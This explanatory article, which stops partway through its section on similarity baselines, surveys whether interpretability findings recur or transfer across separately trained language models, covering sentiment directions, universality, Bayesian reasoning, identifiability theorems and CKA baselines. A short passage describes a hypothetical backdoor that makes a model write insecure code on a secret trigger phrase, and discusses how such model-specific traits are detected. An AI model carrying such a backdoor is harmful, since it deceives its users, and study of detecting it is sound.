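# Cross-model transfer as a test of whether an interpretability finding is real

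## What it means for a finding to appear in a second model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Most of their results concern a single network, such as a report that a certain pattern of numbers inside a language model represents a certain property of the text. No one has a list of correct explanations to check these reports against, so it is often unclear which to believe. One proposed check is to look for the same result in a separately trained network.

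Suppose, for example, that a researcher finds a pattern in one model that seems to encode sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, and then looks for it in a second model. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, using two families of models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia. Their study also illustrates most of the relevant terms.

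### Directions, probes and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and the activations at a given layer make up its representation of the input there. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output:

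h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + f_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The term a_ℓ comes from the attention heads, which move information between token positions, and f_ℓ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

Tigges and colleagues gave short templated film reviews to GPT-2 small, half filled in with positive words and half with negative ones, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They subtracted the average vector for the negative reviews from the average for the positive ones to get a direction from negative to positive sentiment. They also found directions with four other methods, including a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. In the model's first layer, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A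 random direction had a similarity of no more than 0.024 with any of them.

A feature is a property of the input that a model encodes, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. There are exceptions, such as the language models Bereska and Gavves (2024) point to in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which represent the days of the week in a circle that no single direction can capture. When the assumption holds, the dot product of the activations with the direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, which is called steering, should change the model's behaviour.

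Researchers who have no particular property in mind often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hope each entry will turn out to be a feature. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced for film reviews in GPT-2 small has nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie", and others read from all three words when the model predicts how the review ends.

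### Three meanings of "real"

Calling the sentiment direction real may mean that the activations contain the information, that the model uses it, or that "sentiment" is the right description of it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a finding when another is false.

Presence is the easiest to show. Tigges and colleagues took ordinary web text, selected the tokens at either extreme of the sentiment direction, and had GPT-4 label their sentiment. Classifying these tokens as positive or negative by their position along the direction matched GPT-4's labels 78 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the method used to find the direction. This is good evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether later parts of the network use it. With probes, success may also owe more to what the probe has learned than to what the model represents.

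To show that a model uses a representation, a researcher has to intervene on it. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b's activations, at every token and every layer, while the model classified film reviews it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 62 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. This specificity control was needed because any change to the activations might have lowered accuracy.

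The direction that best detects a concept in a model can differ from the direction that best steers the model's behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of candidate directions in three models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The range ran from the plain difference between the class averages to a version corrected for the spread within each class, which classifies better. They scored every candidate as a probe and as a steering direction, holding constant how much steering disturbed the model on unrelated text. Steering worked best with directions nearer the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is probably because a classifier benefits from any variation that helps it separate the classes, including variation that has little to do with how the model's behaviour changes.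 A researcher looking for "the sentiment direction" in a second model therefore needs to specify what the direction is for.

The hardest of the three questions to settle is whether the description is right. Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one general sentiment direction or only the main trend among several narrower ones, and they suspected that it would split further. A later paper, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), gives their doubt some support by separating a shared sentiment direction from a structured remainder that depends on usage. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between whether a feature truly exists in the representation and how easily a person can understand its description, so a clear label can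 still be wrong.

The most thorough early attempt to check a description of what neurons do is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which gives seven arguments that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Images optimised to excite the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons respond to synthetic curves as expected. As a photograph is rotated, one neuron stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. The incoming weights implement a curve-detecting procedure, and later neurons use the output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, weights that the researchers set by hand, following their own explanation, largely reproduced the behaviour. All seven tests take place within one network, so evidence from a second model has to add something they leave out.

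### Recurrence and transfer

A finding such as the sentiment direction can recur in a second model or transfer to it. It recurs if rerunning the same procedure on the second model's own activations produces a similar direction. It transfers if the direction found in the first model still detects or changes sentiment when applied to the second. Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions separately in each model, so they showed recurrence in GPT-2 and Pythia.

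Recurrence depends on the procedure, so if the same film-review template is used on both models, a quirk of the template can appear in both results. Transfer is a more specific test, because an object fixed in advance, such as a direction, has to work in a model it was not fitted to. The natural baseline is the second model's native direction, which a researcher would have found by working in that model from the start. Matching the native direction, doing half as well, and merely beating chance are three different results.

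How closely the two models are related also matters. Rai and colleagues list the ways in which compared models can differ: size, training data, architecture and the random seed that sets the initial weights. If two models differ only in the seed, their agreement shows that a finding does not depend on one particular training run, but not that it would hold with other data or another architecture. Models that one developer releases under a common name in several sizes are less closely related, and models from different developers are less closely related still, though even these may have learned from largely the same web pages.

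Whether a finding appears in a second model can depend on which model is chosen. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how transformers with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters judge which of two numbers is larger. Within the Qwen family, the circuits look alike at every size, and a few identifiable attention heads write the relevant signal. In the other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. A researcher who tested only Qwen models would have seen the finding recur each time and might well have mistaken it for a general fact about transformers.

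### Why raw vectors do not match

Two models can encode sentiment in the same way and still have different sentiment vectors. Suppose model A's activations contain only two numbers, and it encodes "happy" as (1, 0) and "formal" as (0, 1). Model B is model A with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so it encodes "happy" as (0, 1) and "formal" as (−1, 0). B's later layers are adjusted for the rotation, so the two models give identical outputs for every input.

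The two models compute the same thing, but a researcher who compares their "happy" vectors directly would miss this. The cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero, so the models appear to have nothing in common. Steering is also misleading, because adding A's "happy" vector, (1, 0), to B's activations pushes them directly away from B's "formal" vector. B becomes less formal and no happier, and the researcher would record a failure to transfer.

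Real networks have the same freedom. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) describes it in general form. If we replace the activations h at some layer with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and build M⁻¹ into the layers that follow, those layers recover h, since M⁻¹Mh = h, and the network's output does not change. Nothing in training favors one of these versions over another, apart from any bias the architecture introduces.

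How much a model's internal representation can change without affecting its computation depends on the part of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual axes, so one can rotate it and preserve the computation. Inside a feed-forward block, a rotation would mix neurons that a nonlinear function treats separately, and the harmless change is to reorder the neurons. It therefore makes sense to look for neuron-by-neuron counterparts inside such a block, but much less sense to do so in the residual stream.

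Models from different families may also have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, which cannot be added together. The scale of their activations can differ greatly too. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary within a class, averaged over dimensions, and got about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

The first of two remedies is to fit a map, a function that turns A's activations into B's, by running both models on the same texts. In the toy example, the right map is the rotation that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). It takes A's "happy" to (0, 1), which is B's "happy", and steering works again. For real models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map plus an offset on neutral sentences without sentiment labels, so that the map could not learn the concept under test. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, while a general linear map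 can stretch and shear, so success with a rotation is stronger evidence that the two models arrange their concepts alike. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on some words, and it approximately carried the directions for other words from one model to another.

The other remedy is to compare only what a rotation preserves, chiefly the angles between vectors within each model, which requires no map. If model A has a third word, "cheerful", at (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with "happy" is 0.8. In model B, "cheerful" is at (−0.6, 0.8), and its cosine similarity with B's "happy" is also 0.8. A researcher can see that the two tables of similarities are identical without knowing how either model is rotated. This shows that the models share an arrangement of concepts, but it doesn't provide a vector that would steer B.

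### The universality hypothesis

Well before researchers worked on large language models, they asked whether separate networks learn the same things. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-style image classifiers on the same photographs, changing only the random initial weights. The four networks reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. Li and colleagues then recorded how strongly each neuron responded to a large set of images and, for each neuron, looked for the one in another network with the most strongly correlated responses.

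Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first layer, 17 percent of the neurons in one network had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 percent over the next three layers, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. Part of the mismatch came from matching neurons one to one. In the first two layers, a handful of neurons in one network could often predict a neuron in the other that had no single partner. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently, much as models A and B share a plane but use different axes for it. Their prediction method worked badly for the deeper layers, and they could not say why, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the mismatch there was real.

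Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", alongside their proposals that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that curve detectors, and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They warned that correlated responses, the kind of evidence Li and colleagues had collected, can mislead, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects a dog's body will fire on many of the same photographs even though they are different features. They thought a proper test would first establish what a feature is in one model and then show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, forms in others.

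They cared about the claim largely because of its implications for research. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these do not change every year. Rai and colleagues make the same point about model size, noting that much of the detailed work uses toy or small models and that its value for large ones depends on the findings carrying over. The hypothesis thus suggests studying what recurs first, since an explanation of a recurring feature applies to many models. Induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, became the best-known case in language models.

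Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the universality hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles govern the solutions, but each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily. The researchers trained small networks on a mathematical task, such as finding the result of two successive rearrangements of five objects. The networks consistently learned one general algorithm, which turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. But several families of matrices work, and which of them a network used varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

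Barez and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. In their weak form, models share algorithms and recurring patterns of computation, while in the strong form their internal representations converge on a shared standard form. They read the evidence up to late 2026 as supporting the weak form, because attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. The strong form has less support, mostly from similarity scores between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak form is true, a researcher who has found a sentiment direction in one model may reasonably expect the next model to handle sentiment by a similar method, but will still have to find where and how it does so.

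## When recurrence should raise confidence, in theory

Finding the same thing in a second model supports the original finding only if a real finding is more likely to recur than a spurious one. If a faulty method produces a sentiment direction in every network, getting one from a second model adds no evidence, even if the two results agree closely.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds that a finding is real, after it recurs, are

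odds after = odds before × P(recurs | real) / P(recurs | not real)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher gives a finding a 0.3 chance of being real, and real findings of its kind recur 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 such findings, 30 are real and 24 of those recur. If artefacts recur 60 percent of the time, 42 of the 70 artefacts recur too. Of the 66 recurring findings, 24 are real, so confidence rises only from 0.3 to 0.36. If artefacts recur 5 percent of the time, 3.5 of the 70 recur, and confidence rises to 24/27.5, or 0.87.

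With these invented numbers, confidence in the first case would reach only 0.42 even if real findings always recurred. A researcher gains far more by choosing a test that artefacts are unlikely to pass.

The answer also depends on what "real" means. A direction that tracks formality may help separate positive from negative reviews, and may recur very reliably across models, but the claim that it represents sentiment would still be false.

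### Other reasons a finding might recur

Some methods produce findings in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that appeared to predict human emotions. The paper shows something similar in BERT, a language model, with its weights randomised. Some components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, and a probe classified the sentences better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations. It is harder to rule out effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a randomised network. The paper therefore recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised network to estimate directly how often this kind of artefact would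 recur.

The choice of test sentences can have the same effect. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", using activations from the last token, which is the full stop in both. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that differs, so the comparison mixes truth with word identity. Across six models, removing the full stop cut the average advantage of a full probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The missing full stop would have made truth look almost one-dimensional in models of several architectures.

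Models with the same training data can learn the same misleading pattern. If favourable film reviews on the web tend to be more formal, two models may both have a formality direction that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and a researcher may label it "sentiment" in both. A shared architecture or training objective can also push models towards similar internal representations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that vision models cluster by objective, with no obvious clustering by architecture or size. But the objectives largely coincide with particular datasets, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. A feature can recur for these reasons and still be real in the models that have it, but the shared causes limit how far the finding generalises, and a wrong description of the feature can recur too.

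The last rival explanation is common ancestry. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and another in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made the second model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, so this is close to finding the feature twice in one model. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, also relates models, but less closely.

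### How independent separately trained models are

A model's ancestry is often undocumented, but some of it can be inferred from the weights. The test in Thakur and Khoury (2026), *Training Leaves Traces*, perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models in benchmarks on GPT-2 and a simpler type of network. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Across 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every pair whose starting weights were not independent. But these tests are valid regardless of the training data, so a result of independence is not evidence that two models were trained on separate data. Thakur and Khoury's score also groups distilled models with unrelated ones.

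That gap matters because distillation can pass unexpected traits from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a prompt saying it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect between models with independent initial weights, and their theory attributed the effect to a shared starting point.

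In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report a more detailed experiment that complicates that account. They gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal and measured the share of students that ended up favouring it more than any control student did. The share was 97 percent when teacher and student came from the same model, 47 percent when they had the same initial weights but had seen their training data in a different order, and 19 percent when both the weights and the order differed. Among these students, the median gain in the animal's probability fell from 35 percentage points to 6 and then to 0.8 across the same three conditions. In the OLMo family, however, sharing only the initial weights gave 37 percent, less than the 48 percent from sharing only the training corpus. Shared initial weights can therefore help a great deal but aren't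 necessary, and a weak effect appeared even between Pythia and OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also found that some models in PolyPythia, a public suite built for comparing training runs, had the same initial weights, although their creators had released them as having different ones. Tang's team had to retrain two models to make the comparison. Models in even a carefully documented suite may be less independent than they appear.

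Distillation doesn't explain every agreement between models. Before measuring how 14 small models arrange their truth directions for different categories of fact, Vicidomini predicted that shared distillation lineage would account for the similarities. All 91 pairs of models agreed to some degree, but two models trained from scratch without a teacher ranked above both distilled families. This is evidence against distillation as the explanation in that case, but shared web text remains a possible cause.

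Models with no known connection also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

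*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the common transformer architecture as causes, but did not test them separately. The correlation shows that separately trained models are not independent samples of what a model could learn, though it doesn't show that they have matching circuits.

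### Why a tenth sibling adds little

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated observations are worth. If k observations have an average pairwise correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. The last four judges added only 0.22 of a vote. At that correlation, no number of further judges could bring the total above about 2.6.

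Models from the same family tend to share more errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If false interpretability findings were correlated to the same degree, an assumption made here only for illustration, nine equally weighted models from one family would be equivalent to 1.72 independent models. Adding a tenth from that family would raise the figure to 1.73, while adding one from another family instead would raise it to 1.84, again with equal weights. Models that differ only in their random seed may share even more errors.

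Testing more siblings cannot rule out a quirk of the data they all share, but testing a new family can help. Suppose nine siblings show a finding, and the researcher thinks a general feature and a quirk of the shared data are equally likely explanations. The tenth sibling should show the finding under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and testing that sibling leaves the odds unchanged. If a general feature would appear in another family 80 percent of the time and the quirk 10 percent, the likelihood ratio is 8, and seeing the finding there raises confidence in the general feature from 0.5 to 0.89.

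### Hard tasks and few solutions

All this assumes that real features usually recur. One argument for this is that a hard task has few solutions, so networks that solve it well must resemble each other. Cao and Yamins (2024) named this idea contravariance because the variety of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

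They distinguish two kinds of match. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus an offset turns one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual neurons correspond one to one, apart from scale. In their first theorem, they prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every neuron in the earlier layer that is used for the task must have its own counterpart in the other network.

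The proof relies on the nonlinear function between layers. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a bend, so if the two networks had bends in different places, their next layers could not match. Therefore, at least a fraction m/d of the neurons must correspond, where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of active neurons the layer needs to support a solution. A task is hard, in this sense, when m is close to d.

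By a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, they are strongly aligned at the layer before it, and so on back through the network. The theorem assumes that no layer has redundant neurons and that the weights lie outside an exceptional set of zero volume. It is not known whether trained networks meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is probably not tiny in practice, because larger models keep improving and so must be using their extra capacity, but this evidence is indirect.

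The version for approximately aligned networks is also hard to apply. Its bound on misalignment multiplies the squared error by a factor for every layer, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated those factors for real architectures. If the error could double at each layer, ten layers would multiply its square by about a million, and the theorem would be useful only if the initial error were tiny. For transformers, the neuron-level result applies inside feed-forward blocks, with a counterpart for attention heads. In the residual stream, where researchers usually look for steering directions, only the weaker match carries over.

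Contravariance therefore gives reason to expect a feature to recur across models when the task requires it, but not when several solutions work equally well. For example, the small networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied used different families of matrices depending on the random seed.

### Representations fixed by the training objective

Another group of theorems starts from what models output. A language model's last step can be written as

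p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the final representation of the text x and g(y) is a vector for the possible next token y. Suppose a second model, with f̃ and g̃, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Subtracting the vector of one reference token from all the others removes the normalising constant and leaves

f(x) · g₀(y) = f̃(x) · g̃₀(y)

for every x and y, where g₀ and g̃₀ are the vectors after subtraction. If the representations have d dimensions, we can choose d tokens whose g₀ vectors point in independent directions. This gives d linear equations, and solving them yields f(x) = A f̃(x) for a single matrix A. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains an early proof of this kind, with A invertible.

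The result assumes identical output probabilities, equal dimensions, and "diversity", meaning that the text and token vectors each span the whole space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the last two assumptions. Without them, the linear map connects only the parts of the representations that affect the output. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

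An invertible linear map preserves parallel lines and the success of linear probes, but it can change angles. The theorem therefore supports comparing models through a fitted map more than comparing cosine similarities. It also covers only the final representation, so the hidden layers may differ.

Real models' output distributions never match exactly, and a near match may not be enough. The proof uses the logarithm of every token's probability, and these logarithms can differ widely for very unlikely tokens even when the two models' output distributions are almost the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) analyses a limiting case of this, in which both models' probability for the same token approaches 1 and the difference between their output distributions approaches zero.

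Another training objective can produce a stronger match. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give related inputs similar representations, while an extra term stops it from giving every input the same one. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that separately trained JEPAs can learn representations that differ only by a rotation, even if one is trained only on photographs and the other only on captions. (The hypothesis is that different kinds of model converge on one representation of the world as they grow.) If the training pairs relate the same underlying scenes in both cases, the two encoders are solving the same problem with different kinds of input. When that problem has only one solution up to rotation, both encoders must reach it.

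The theorem assumes a finite set of scenes, inputs that each determine their scene, the same pairing of scenes for both encoders, and training that reaches the exact optimum. To guarantee a unique solution for one standard type of JEPA, Balestriero and LeCun also need a gap in the eigenvalues of the matrix that records how often scenes are paired. If the encoders use different pairings, Balestriero and LeCun bound the resulting mismatch, but the bound loosens as the gap narrows. For next-token prediction, they too find that the objective determines the representation at best up to an invertible linear map.

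In practice the agreement is partial. Balestriero and LeCun trained image and text encoders separately on 29,000 captioned photographs and fitted one rotation between their representations. The right caption came first among 1,000 candidates for 4.4 percent of test photographs, which is 44 times chance. The correlation between the representations was 0.70 along the leading direction and about 0.1 by the sixtieth. Prominent features may therefore recur more reliably than minor ones, although noise in the minor directions would produce the same trend.

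These theorems give more reason to expect a feature to recur across models, whether or not the researcher has labelled it correctly. If A maps a sentiment direction from one model to another, it maps a formality direction just as well, even if the researcher has mislabelled that direction as sentiment. Convergence therefore strengthens the case that a shared structure exists but does little to show that anyone has described it correctly.

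### Real features that belong to one model

A developer could fine-tune a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. The mechanism behind this backdoor would be real even if no other model had it. Tang and colleagues gave their teacher models animal preferences, which are a harmless example of the same kind of model-specific trait.

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for such features in publicly released models. They used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models at once. Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because an entry that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Besides the Qwen feature, they found one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for refusing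 to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B. Steering with these features changed the models' behaviour as expected, which is good evidence that they are real.

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they used a fitted linear map to carry its direction into the other model, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. A feature that failed to transfer scored as more exclusive. A poor map can also cause this failure, and in tests on synthetic data their method sometimes labelled shared concepts as exclusive. But the procedure shows how a researcher can have strong evidence for a feature in one model and still expect it to be missing from another.

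The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. In the opening example, which assumes that real features recur 80 percent of the time and artefacts 5 percent, a failure to recur would cut confidence from 0.3 to 0.08. If real features of this kind recur only 30 percent of the time, confidence falls only to 0.24. If artefacts also recur 60 percent of the time, a failure raises confidence to 0.43, because an artefact would probably have shown up again. For example, if someone suspects that fine-tuning introduced a backdoor, finding no sign of it in the model from before the fine-tuning supports the suspicion.

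A mechanism's failure to recur in a second model can refute the claim that it is general. One clear counterexample disproves the claim that all transformers compare numbers in the same way, but testing a claim about most transformers requires counting across many model families. A counterexample is clear only if the second model can do the task and the method could have found the mechanism there, even at a different layer. The number-comparison circuit that recurs throughout the Qwen family but not in other families is not a general account of transformers, though it may still describe Qwen accurately.

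## Similarity scores between whole representations

The best-known evidence that separately trained models converge comes from similarity scores. To compute one, a researcher runs two models on the same inputs, records all the activations at a chosen layer of each, and calculates a single number for how similar the two sets are. This doesn't require picking out a feature first. But the score means little unless we know which differences between the models it leaves out and how high two unrelated models would score.

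### Two common scores

Suppose two models process the same n sentences. We can stack the first model's activations into a matrix X, with one row per sentence and one column per dimension, and the second model's into a matrix Y. The dot product of two rows of X measures how similar those two sentences are in the first model, and the dot product of the same rows of Y measures their similarity in the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares the two models' tables of these similarities, which doesn't require fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's.

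After subtracting the mean from every column, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of sentences, of their similarity in one model times their similarity in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Rotating a model's activation space or multiplying all its activations by a constant does not change its CKA with another model, so the two toy models that differed by a 90-degree rotation have a CKA of exactly 1. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. If one model's activations vary equally along two uncorrelated directions, and a second model is identical except that its activations are three times as large along one of them, their CKA is 10/(√2 × √82), or 0.78. Two language models with identical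 outputs may differ by such a stretch, so their CKA can be well below 1.

Kornblith and colleagues avoided scores that ignore stretching for a practical reason. When a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other, so a score that ignores all such maps is the same for every pair of models. They also found that the directions with the most variance were similar in networks trained from different random starts, and a score that ignored stretching would lose that information.

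The other common score, mutual nearest neighbours, uses less of the geometry. For each input i, we list the k inputs nearest to it in model A, written N_A(i), and the k nearest in model B, written N_B(i). The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Rotation and uniform scaling also leave this score unchanged, as does any distortion that, for each input, keeps the other inputs in the same order from nearest to farthest. Two models can therefore score a perfect 1 even if every distance between inputs differs from one model to the other.

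### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing the scene. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with scale. One reason is that more general models have to solve more tasks at once, and fewer representations work for all of them (contravariance). Another is that a larger model is more likely to reach the best representation.

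Huh and colleagues took some of their evidence from earlier work. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a fitted linear layer in between. The combined network still performed well, even though one classifier was trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models, which they grouped by performance on a set of benchmark tasks. Models in the stronger groups shared more neighbours with one another than models in the weaker groups did.

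They also compared language models trained only on text with vision models trained only on images, giving the language models captions from Wikipedia and the vision models the matching pictures. The overlap between a language model's neighbour lists and a vision model's rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

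But the overlap was small in absolute terms. A typical pair, the vision model DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA, scores 0.135 with k = 10, which means that on average they share between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. The trend also depended on which score was used. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

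### How high unrelated models score

Let X and Y be n × d matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the two "models" have nothing in common. YᵀX has d² entries, each a sum of n random products whose square averages n, so the numerator of CKA is about nd². The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX also contribute about nd² to its squared norm, and its d diagonal entries, each close to n, contribute another n²d. The same goes for YᵀY. Therefore

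CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 768 would score about 0.43, and two of width 4,096 would score 0.80. A plot of these scores against model size would look like convergence. Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. A random list of k neighbours contains any particular input with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected score with k = 10 is about 0.01, regardless of model width.

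These CKA figures assume isotropic data, meaning data that vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which lowers the baseline. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random re-pairings of the inputs:

√(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio, PR, is an effective number of dimensions. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions, so it is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and rises as the variation spreads out. If both models had a hypothetical participation ratio of 50, unrelated activations on 1,024 inputs would score only about 0.05. The inflation in any real comparison therefore has to be measured from the activations.

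Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this for comparisons between language and vision models. They identified an effect of depth as well as width. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models allow 2,304. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one tends to rise with the number of comparisons. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models using random numbers, the top CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

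Their correction handles both effects at once. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that captions no longer go with their own pictures, and recompute the highest score over all pairs of layers, using the same shuffle in every layer. Each model keeps its width, depth and spread of activations, and only the pairing is lost. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores for mismatched data. From this they take a threshold τ that mismatched data would exceed no more than 5 percent of the time, and they rescale the observed score s:

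calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.43, for example, becomes 0.12.

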